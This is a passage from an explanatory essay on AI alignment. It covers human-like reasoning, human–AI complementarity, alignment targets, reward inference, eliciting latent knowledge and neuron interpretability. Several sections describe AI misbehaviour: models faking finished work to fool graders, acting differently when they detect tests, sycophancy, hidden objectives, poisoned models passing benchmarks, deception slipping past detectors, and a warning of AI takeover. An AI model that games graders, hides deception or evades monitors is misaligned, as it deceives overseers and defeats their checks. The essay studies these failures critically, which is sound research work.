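People are poor judges of whether they have understood a feature. Colin and colleagues' participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the model that scored lowest on the clicking task. A company that only asks users whether a system makes sense to them could therefore get the wrong answer.

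### Systems that reason like their users

In some jobs, people may want an AI system to reason as they do, as well as to have representations they can interpret. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should learn to build systems that reason as their users would with enough time and information, and that report this reasoning truthfully. In one of their examples, a doctor has to let an AI system decide which patient gets a kidney. The doctor might prefer a system that decides as the doctor would when calm and rested over an equally accurate one that decides in an unfamiliar way.

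In a survey, 150 people in the United States considered three imaginary systems that were equally accurate. The first could not explain its decisions. The second explained them accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third also explained them accurately, and its designers had made it reason like a thoughtful, informed person. Of the respondents, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the third.

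That question sets a low bar, so it is more informative that a clear majority preferred the human-like system in only five of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to have any preference for predicting the weather and scheduling meetings. When participants considered self-driving cars and kidney allocation in more detail, more than a quarter said it was essential that the system decide much as they would, and another quarter said it was very desirable.

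The descriptions may have biased the answers, since "thoughtful, informed person" sounds better than "foreign". The survey also made the systems equally accurate, so it doesn't show how many patients' lives people would give up for familiar reasoning. And it measured what people want, which may differ from what helps them. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether people understand an explanation better when the reasoning behind it is familiar.

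Their argument is strongest for moral decisions and for systems that act in someone's place. A forecast of rain can be checked against the weather, however it was produced, but there is no such check on who should get a kidney, so a doctor may reasonably care whether the system gives weight to the right things. Predicting the doctor's past choices isn't enough to show that it does. Engineers often model such choices as a weighted sum, for example by adding points for each year on the waiting list and subtracting points for poor health. But when researchers interviewed people about how they decide, many described rules with thresholds, such as ruling out anyone below a certain chance of survival. The two methods can agree on most patients and still treat someone just below the threshold very differently.

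### The value of different errors

Familiar reasoning has a cost if the machine is supposed to catch people's mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine each judge correctly whether a tumour is present in 90% of a set of scans. A perfect arbiter, who always picks the right answer when they disagree, will fail only on the scans that both get wrong. If *p* is the accuracy they share and κ measures how far their errors coincide beyond chance, then

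share that both get wrong = (1 − *p*)² + κ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For two observers at 90%, this gives:

| Their errors | Arbiter fails | They disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (κ = 0) | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| Somewhat alike (κ = 0.22) | 3% | 14% | 96.5% |
| Identical (κ = 1) | 10% | 0% | 90% |

This gain from combining observers who make different errors is called complementarity. If both observers make the same errors, the second adds nothing. The hospital may not notice, because their agreement looks reassuring.

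A less accurate machine can even be the better partner. If it is right on only 85% of scans but its errors are independent of the person's, the arbiter fails on 1.5% of scans, half as often as with the 90%-accurate machine whose κ is 0.22.

The silhouette test of current models gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. By the same reasoning, a typical participant and Claude Opus 4.5 would both be wrong on about 13% of the silhouettes. For the participant and Claude Sonnet 5, which is as accurate as Opus 4.5 but less human-like, the figure would be about 11%. The test used so few silhouettes that this difference could be chance.

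### Why real teams fall short

Hospitals don't have perfect arbiters. Usually the person who made one of the two judgements also has to settle the disagreement. For the pair with a κ of 0.22, both are right on 83% of scans and they disagree on 14%, so

team accuracy = 83% + 14% × share of disagreements settled correctly

Settling every disagreement correctly gives 97% accuracy. Settling 70% of them correctly gives about 93%, and settling them by coin toss gives 90%, which either observer could achieve alone.

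It is harder for a person and a machine together to do better than the machine alone when the machine is more accurate than the person. If the machine is right on 90% of scans and the person on 75%, with independent errors, they disagree on 30% of scans, and the machine is right on three quarters of those. The person therefore has to settle more than 75% of the disagreements correctly for the team to beat the machine.

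Experiments fit this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The people who knew birds could apparently tell when to trust the AI. The experiments were published by mid-2023, so the AI systems in them are weaker than today's. With stronger systems, the person will more often be the weaker partner.

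Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists a machine's predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own evidence. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they had already seen, though the two partly overlapped, which amounts to assuming that κ is 0 when it is higher. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the machine than to both.

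Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This is a difficulty for Keswani and colleagues' proposal, because a system that reasons like its user may be most persuasive when it makes the same mistake the user was about to make.

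Teams of people and models can do better if engineers train the model to work with a person. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained networks to concentrate on the cases that people find hard and to pass others to a person. This worked better for classifying galaxies and detecting cancer in tissue samples than training a network for accuracy alone and adding the person afterwards.

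A much larger test was MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women. An AI system scored the risk on each mammogram, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two radiologists. False alarms were about as common, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appearing between screenings, against 1.76 with the usual method, so the reduced reading did not lead to more missed cancers.

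The trial compared the team with radiologists but not with the machine alone, so it can't show that the team outperformed both. But the machine was used partly to select which cases warranted a second radiologist, and that doesn't require anyone to resolve a disagreement between person and machine.

### When to want likeness

Designers have good reason to make a model human-like when people's own judgement determines what counts as right. A program that sorts someone's photographs should put a picture of a fox with the pictures of cats because the owner will look for it there. Similarly, a system that makes moral choices on a doctor's behalf should reason as the doctor does, as long as the doctor would stand by that reasoning on reflection.

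Being more human-like may also help when someone must understand or supervise the system. The designer should test whether people predict the system better, as Colin and colleagues did with clicks, rather than rely on how well people feel they understand it. If the goal is learning from few examples, the designer should check that using human judgements gives better results than a control like Muttenthaler and colleagues' teacher, which did not use them.

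A machine meant to catch what people miss should make different errors from theirs, but it can still use their concepts. A network could report "a cluster of calcium deposits, upper left", as a radiologist would, and still miss different tumours from the ones radiologists miss. Retraining it on radiologists' judgements might bring its errors, as well as its concepts, closer to theirs, so the hospital should measure κ before and after. Different errors help only if the team can tell whether the machine or the radiologist is wrong, so the hospital should also measure how often its radiologists are right when they overrule the machine.

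## Whether human behaviour is the right target

A hospital can check a machine's reading of a mammogram against later tests that show whether the woman had cancer. Designers of chatbots and household assistants rarely have such a check, so they have to choose a target to train and test the system against. Human behaviour is only one possible target.

### Four targets

Suppose someone is trying to eat less sugar and has an assistant that orders her food. Its designers could aim for at least four different things:

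| Target | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | She eats cake most evenings | Records of her choices |
| What they command | She tells the assistant to order cake | Her instructions |
| What they approve | She gives five stars to the reply that one slice won't hurt | Her ratings |
| What they would endorse on reflection | She would have cake on birthdays and fruit on other days | Only indirect |

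Alignment to human purposes is closest to reflective endorsement, because a purpose is something a person would stand by after thinking it over and knowing the facts. Her behaviour, commands and approval are measurable proxies for what she really wants. They are useful because they often match her purposes, but each can differ from them.

### When the proxies miss

What people do on a road can conflict with what they want from it, as when drivers speed past schools. A system can also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then treats their purchases as proof that they like the product. If engineers train such software to predict and increase purchases, it will get better at manipulating people, and the sales records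 will look like evidence that it serves them well.

The driving model CoPhy illustrates the trouble with commands. In *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) show it responding to instructions in ordinary language. In one scene, a person tells the car to accelerate through a stop sign at a junction, and it does. In another, the car is slowing for a red light when the user says the situation is urgent and tells it to run the light, and it obeys. Wu and colleagues call this obedience at the stop sign "a crucial capability", although elsewhere in the paper they count ignoring a stop sign as a failure of other systems.

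CoPhy obeys commands because of how it chooses a path. It generates 256 candidate paths, scores how well each fits the command, and discards any that score below 0.7. From the rest, it picks the one that looks best physically, based on a forecast of the next four seconds. Without a command, the model scores the paths against its own reading of the scene, including signs and traffic rules. A command replaces that reading. Wu and colleagues got the highest driving scores with a cut-off of 0.6, but they chose 0.7 to exclude paths that disobeyed the user.

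The CoPhy paper stresses that the physical checks stay on, so the car should still avoid collisions. But stop signs often stand where drivers can't see what is coming, and a forecast based on the car's sensors can't include a cyclist hidden behind a wall. The passenger presumably wants to arrive safely as well as quickly, and the cyclist never agreed to the risk. A real emergency might justify running a light, but CoPhy cannot check whether there is one. The paper's examples are a few illustrated scenes from recorded driving data, which show that the model can obey such commands but don't measure how often it would.

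Approval can be a poor target for training even when people are sincere. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained language models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models became more sycophantic (telling people what they wanted to hear), made substantially more errors, and were more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Someone who asks whether a rumour is true wants the correct answer, even if she would rate a sympathetic "yes" more highly.

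Reflective endorsement avoids these failures by definition, but designers can't observe it. People's considered wants also change. Someone who takes up the piano may come to love music that used to bore her, and neither her earlier nor her later taste is better informed. People adapt their wants to bad circumstances, too. A system confident about what someone would endorse might also overrule what she says. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

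### What a choice of cake reveals

Engineers might hope to get round this by working backwards from what people do to what they want, as inverse reinforcement learning tries to. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person as a combination of two things. One is a reward function, which says how much she wants each outcome. The other is a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her skill, habits and biases:

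planner(wants) = behaviour

An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both of the others. Suppose someone picks cake over salad. At least three accounts fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Well | Cake |
| Salad | Badly | Salad |
| Neither more than the other | By habit | Either |

Any set of wants fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof pairs any wants with a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants.

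Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is another action. If she says that she wanted the salad, the observer still has to assume that she knows what she wanted and is telling the truth.

The mistake could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related theorem about a helper that knows nothing about how well a person's choices reflect her wants. Whatever the helper does, some set of wants that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible.

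### Why the simplest account does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. A common way to measure a theory's simplicity exactly is by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. Preferring the shortest program rules out many silly theories, but not the silly accounts of what a person wants.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the cake-eater's choices is 10,000 characters long. Any account that fits her choices can reproduce them by applying its planner to the wants it assigns her, so no such account can be much shorter than that. The account on which she acts by habit is barely longer, because it is just that program plus a line specifying that she wants nothing. On another account of about the same length, she wants at every moment to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.

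An even simpler way to reverse her wants is to put a minus sign in front of everything she wants in the sensible account, and another in front of her planner so that it picks the worst option instead of the best. The two minus signs cancel, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. The program is only a few characters longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a competent person who wants cake from an incompetent one who wants salad.

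These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say how large this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it, and the trick with the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

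### What a few assumptions can do

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They hope that a small set of these assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

The most common assumption in machine learning is that people make random errors but tend to choose what they want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formula, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to

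e^(β × value of the choice)

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If she picks cake on 80% of occasions, cake is four times as likely as salad, so

β × (value of cake − value of salad) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

The data determine only this product. If β is 1, she values cake 1.39 units more than salad. If β is −1, so that she tends to choose what she wants less, she values salad 1.39 units more. Assuming that β is positive rules out the second reading.

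The formula relies on the assumption that people's errors are random, which can be wrong. If someone is trying to eat less sugar but gives in whenever she sees a cake, her errors follow a pattern. An observer who uses the formula will conclude that she wants cake, and more data will make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

A richer assumption might help. Suppose she picks cake 80% of the time at the counter but salad 70% of the time when she orders a day ahead. If we assume that people choose more wisely in advance, we can infer that she wants salad. That assumption is plausible for someone on a diet, but the data don't establish it, and another observer could say that she only discovers what she wants when the food is in front of her.

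Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that researchers can list every human bias, and a machine that tries to learn people's biases along with their wants faces the original problem again. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and can change even within one person who hears an argument. The reply therefore works best where people broadly agree on what counts as a mistake. Hardly anyone thinks that a person who walks into a glass door wanted to, but it is much harder to say whether someone who works every weekend is making a mistake, and a machine that infers what she wants has to assume an answer.

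### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should stop treating people's preferences as the target. They accept that learning a user's preferences may be enough for a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip. For a general assistant, they propose aligning it with standards that suit its social role, and they want the people it affects to negotiate those standards.

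They suggest that a good assistant would not be too sure that it knew what someone wanted, or assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person decide instead of pretending to know which option is best. It would put the person's values ahead of a passing request, and let those values change without manipulating her. It would also respect other people, so it might refuse to help her harm someone.

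The stop sign example shows why this is attractive. A taxi passenger can choose the destination and ask the driver to hurry, but can't excuse the driver from stopping at junctions. The standards of the job already determine which commands count. In the cake example, a good assistant might mention the diet once and then order what she asked for. None of the four targets leads to that answer by itself, because it combines following her command with respecting her longer-term aims.

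Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a post-training method, people rate a model's responses. They usually judge which response is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which they would personally enjoy, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

This also affects whose judgements should count. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, but a standard that everyone affected could accept might give copyright holders a veto. If most raters don't notice some form of discrimination, a majority vote will train the model to ignore it, so developers might give more weight to the judgements of the people it harms.

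One objection is that the proposal postpones the hardest question, which is what the standards should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society will have to decide, but people who disagree about values will also disagree about what makes a good assistant. Existing roles may be a bad guide, too. Many employers once expected a good secretary to cover up for the boss, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. To reject such a standard, people need some idea of what they would endorse on reflection, so a role's standards can't entirely replace what people would endorse as the target for AI. A chatbot that talks to millions of people at once also has no close human equivalent whose standards it could adopt.

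Measurement also remains difficult. To train a model to be a good assistant, developers still have to rely on someone's judgement of whether a response meets the standard, and a response can look truthful without being true. But when there is a standard, a rating can be wrong. If a rater marks a false statement as truthful, another person can check the facts and correct the rating, whereas there is nothing to correct if she only says that she liked it.

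### The case for behaviour as a target

Unlike the other targets, behaviour is something people can observe and record, so they can argue about the same record. Nobody has observed what a person would endorse after ideal reflection, so a company's claim to build AI for that target is hard to disprove. Behaviour can also be evidence against a theory of what someone wants. If she has avoided something all her life, that is a good reason to doubt that she deeply wants it.

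Human behaviour also reflects rules that people follow but can't list. Someone walking down a corridor slows near a blind corner and doesn't cut between two people who are talking. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024), robots learned to move by imitating people. In one experiment, a person filmed a walk round a rectangular corridor with a handheld camera. A robot learned to patrol the same route from the video, without a written definition of patrolling, even though its own camera was much lower. In a dimly lit building with a different layout, however, the robot could follow only part of the route.

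Karnan also collected demonstrations of people steering robots considerately through crowded places. Participants in a study generally preferred a robot that combined imitation with a conventional route planner to one that used either alone. The demonstrations therefore contained something useful that the planner lacked, but imitation alone was not enough.

Finally, people can more easily predict a system that acts as they do, which matters most when they have to react to it, as when cars merge. This is a reason to match human behaviour even where people could endorse something better. If everyone in a country drives on the right, a self-driving car should too, even if driving on the left has advantages.

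These are good reasons to use human behaviour as evidence, and sometimes to follow it as a convention. They are weaker when people's behaviour is the problem. Behaviour is also a poor target when a system can influence it, as with the advertisements.

### Judging a system by its outputs

Safety researchers similarly ask whether a system's good outputs show that it is aligned to human purposes. Block's conversation machine showed that behaviour doesn't always reveal the process that produced it. Safety researchers, by contrast, are unsure what the system will do when nobody is checking its outputs, or when the checkers can't understand them.

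Training for approval makes this doubt worse, because it rewards whatever a grader scores highly. Suppose a model can't finish a programming task. If it admits this, it scores 0. If it produces something that only looks finished, it scores 1 when the grader is fooled and loses *L* points when the grader notices. With a probability *d* that the grader notices, faking has an average score of

(1 − *d*) − *d* × *L*

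This is above 0 whenever *d* is less than 1 ÷ (1 + *L*). If the penalty is 1 point, training favours faking unless graders catch it at least half the time. If the penalty is 4 points, they need to catch it only a fifth of the time. Stricter penalties and better graders both help, but graders can only penalise the fakes they notice, so training may still encourage the kinds they miss. *d* may also fall as models become more capable.

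Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF at OpenAI and recently joined its board, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that people would be powerless to stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, describes the worry behind the warning, which is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

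In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview the following week, Christiano expected better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. His forecast of a takeover also depends on how quickly AI becomes more capable and how well companies contain it. The argument about grading could be right even if the forecast is wrong.

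Models may also recognise when they are being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. If so, good test results are weaker evidence of how these systems behave in ordinary use.

Even without any such adjustment, tests can miss serious faults. Reis and La Cava describe a study in which medical language models trained on data containing deliberate misinformation did as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean data.

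### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of behaviour that fits two different motives, where looking inside the person would show which is the real one. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be calling because his confidence convinces her that he will.

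If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read her code to find out whether she was trying to win or lose. A program trying to win might estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call when that chance is above 50%. A program trying to lose might estimate the chance from Bob's manner and call when it is below 50%. Both could make the same move. The engineer would still have to confirm that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the variables in a neural network have no labels.

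Liu and colleagues tested a more modest use of a model's internals in October 2026. Developers train models to follow values such as honesty, but training on one value can change how a model treats others, as warmth affected accuracy. The researchers tried to predict these side effects before training:

1. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They trained four open base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using two training methods. This gave 392 trained versions to compare.
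2. They wrote 11,188 scenarios, each of which forced a model to choose between two of the 66 values. Another language model scored how well each choice fitted a value, from 0 to 1.
3. They measured how training on one value changed the score for every other value.
4. They represented each value as a direction in the base model's internal activity, by subtracting the average pattern for responses that opposed the value from the average for responses that supported it. They then checked whether training on one value had raised the scores of values with similar directions.

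The measure in step 3 is the share of the possible change that occurred. If a model's score for fairness rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after training on honesty, it has closed half the gap to 1, so the effect is 0.5. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it has lost half its value, so the effect is −0.5.

The predictions were much better than chance, though far from perfect. These are rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two lists are in the same order:

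| Basis for comparing two values | Correlation with the effects of training |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of the values | 0.05 |
| Internal activity, by the best method | 0.45 |
| Approximate ceiling for any such comparison | 0.89 |

The ceiling is below 1 because similarity is symmetric but the effects of training aren't. For example, training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

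Descriptions of values were almost useless for predicting how the values would interact in training, so a company can't safely guess this from the wording of its principles. Some of the information was visible in examples of behaviour, however. When Liu and colleagues compared the text of responses that supported or opposed each value, the predictions were much better than those from descriptions, though still worse than those from internal activity.

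They also trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values, and measured how similar the model's internal directions for those values were. They then inserted a response that violated the values into the conversation, as if the model had already given it, and tested whether the model returned to its values. Models whose values had more similar internal directions were more likely to return to them, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with similarity between the values' written descriptions was only 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

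These internal directions don't show whether a model resembles people, because the study compares values with each other inside the same model. Models still have to be judged by their outputs, since the effects the study predicts are changes in outputs. If a model behaved differently because it detected that the scenarios were tests, the measurements would be wrong, and the predictions would be fitted to those wrong measurements. The largest model had 32 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the leading commercial systems.

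### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Reis and La Cava proposed in 2025 that developers test an AI system's outputs and check its internals, and that they look for faults with different methods from the ones they used to remove them. They compare the usual practice to a cleaner who turns on the ceiling light in a room full of insects. Most of the insects run under the sofa, and the cleaner removes the rest. An inspector who turns on the same light will see a clean room, and would need to shine a torch under the sofa to find the remaining insects.

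Using a second method helps more when the two methods miss different things, as with a radiologist and a machine. If both miss the same badly behaved models, the second makes people more confident without catching any more bad models.

There is some early evidence that combining internal inspection with behavioural tests works. Reis and La Cava describe an exercise in which Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. One team found the objective by inspecting the model's internal features and inserting words into its replies to see how it continued. A single exercise can't establish how much better the combination is than either method alone.

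Using more methods also takes more computing power and produces more false alarms. If ten independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of well-behaved models, about 40% of those models will fail at least one. Internal checks mostly detect concepts that researchers already know to look for, and they can become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

Developers could also make checks on a model's internal activity part of its training. According to Reis and La Cava, Ji and colleagues monitored both a model's outputs and its internal activity during training and substantially reduced its deceptive behaviour. But training a model not to trigger a detector could remove the deception or leave it in a form the detector misses. The detector would give the same reading in both cases, so someone would have to check the model with a method not used in its training.

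## Results and concepts that people do not understand

Looking inside a model helps only if people can understand what they find. People state their purposes in human concepts, such as "safe", "stolen" or "cured", and a machine may use different ones. The household robot had no concept of fragility, so it lacked its owner's knowledge of why people carry vases slowly. A machine with more knowledge than its owner is a harder case, because she still has to judge whether it is doing what she wants.

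### The guarded diamond

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, described this problem through a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each course of action, and chooses one whose predicted pictures look good to the owner.

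Suppose that under one of these courses of action, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict the camera's picture correctly, the system may have to represent the photograph. In that case, the system contains the information the owner needs, but the owner sees only a diamond in the picture.

She could try asking the system whether the diamond is there. Engineers would train a second network, called a reporter, to answer that question from the system's internal state. They would answer it themselves in many cases and adjust the reporter until its answers matched theirs. At least two kinds of reporter would give matching answers. A direct translator reports what the system represents, and a human simulator reports what a person looking at the camera would believe.

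| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two agree on every case that people can check, so more of those cases won't separate them. If the engineers include a hidden theft without realising it, they will label it "yes", and training will penalise the direct translator for correctly answering "no". Training for approval has the same flaw, since it also rewards whatever convinces the person judging the answer.

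More sensors help up to a point. The owner could hide a scale under the diamond and keep its readings out of the reporter's training. She would then catch the thief who used a photograph, but not one who also left a stone of the same weight.

Christiano and colleagues also considered making training favour simpler reporters. This works if something inside the system corresponds closely to "diamond", because the direct translator then only has to read it. If the system represents the vault using concepts that people lack, the translation could be complicated, and simulating a person might be simpler.

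They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could imagine a way for it to fail. The thought experiment therefore shows that good answers on cases people can check don't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how often real training would produce a dishonest one.

### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that the translation will probably be short, because machines will tend to find the concepts that people already have. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone who wants to predict how it will affect things outside its container needs little more than its temperature and pressure, because the motions of individual molecules average out. Any person or machine with that task therefore has a reason to represent those two quantities. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis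 is that much of the world can be summarised in this way, that most everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of learner will arrive at the same ones.

With David Lorell, he has also developed a mathematical version. A summary of several observations is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

1. Once someone knows the summary, the observations give no further information about one another.
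2. Someone could work out the summary even if any one observation were missing.

The bias of a bent coin comes close to meeting both conditions over 10,000 throws. If you know the coin lands heads 60% of the time, seeing one throw doesn't help you predict the next. And if you missed a throw, you could still estimate the bias to within about half a percentage point from the other 9,999. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two observers make the same predictions and each has a summary that meets both conditions, either summary determines the other. For example, one observer might store the bias as 60% and the other as odds of three to two, and each can easily be converted into the other.

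The theorem is sound, but many of the concepts that matter may not meet its conditions. A plant is a weed because the gardener doesn't want it, not because of its leaves or roots. Whether the diamond was stolen similarly depends on who owns it and what they agreed to. Wentworth's supporters can reply that gardeners and owners are part of the world too, so representing what they call a weed would help a machine predict them. But a concept that depends on people in this way is much harder to find than temperature.

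Rough agreement between concepts may also not be enough. The tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggest that different networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. A machine that searches thousands of plans for one that keeps "the diamond" safe may choose a plan that fits its concept of the diamond but not the owner's, such as one that protects a flawless replica instead.

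The hypothesis also does not rule out the human simulator, because a system that deals with people benefits from representing what they believe. Even if "the diamond is there" and "the owner thinks the diamond is there" are both natural concepts, the engineers still have to make the reporter use the first.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The Decoder describes a 2022 study in which McGrath and colleagues nevertheless found human chess concepts in its internal activity. AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces first, then a great deal about openings in a short burst, and refined that knowledge over hundreds of thousands of training steps. This gives some support to Wentworth's view, but chess is a favourable case because its rules give people and machines the same board, pieces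 and goal. A robot in a kitchen is not given an agreed list of the objects there.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Their method had four steps:

1. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and used a standard optimisation method to find directions in its internal activity that distinguished them. Each direction was a candidate concept.
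2. They showed positions that illustrated a candidate to a weaker version of the program, and kept the candidate only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
3. They discarded candidates that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games did.
4. They gave positions illustrating the remaining concepts to four top grandmasters. Each player first tried to solve some, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new ones.

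All four grandmasters did better on the new positions than on the first set. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples.

With only four players, this is weak evidence. If each had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would still have improved one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group of equally strong players who studied other positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from the second set being easier. And because a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, a player could have improved by learning the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play without understanding the concept behind it.

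The second step limits the conclusion further, because Schut and colleagues discarded whatever the weaker program couldn't learn and so kept concepts that were likely to be teachable. This was sensible, since they had very little of the grandmasters' time. The study supports the claim that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but it can't show how much of it people can't learn.

### Neurons with one main job

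Researchers who want to read a network's concepts directly have usually avoided studying individual neurons, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron to represent unrelated concepts when they don't interfere with each other. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model instead of the neurons.

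In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, in whose last layer researchers had found almost no neurons they could easily interpret. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change to its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. In language models, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

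Anthropic researchers reached a similar view in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the first part of that work found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They then tried using neurons for safety work on open models. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

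A network could still be hard to understand as a whole even if each of its neurons were easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire measured how few neurons one model needs at a time. For each piece of text, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need when the same rise in error is allowed. Between the smallest and largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold because the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons. A full account of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has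 a clear label.

Neuron labels also need care. Suppose an engineer finds a neuron in the vault's system that is active whenever the diamond is in view, and labels it "diamond". It might represent the diamond or only the diamond's appearance, and ordinary examples fit both readings. To tell which is right, the engineer would have to stage a theft in which a photograph hides the diamond's absence, and see whether the neuron stops being active. Legible neurons make such experiments much easier to design, but the engineer still has to think of the right one. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's results hold for the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

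### A proof of 17 million lines

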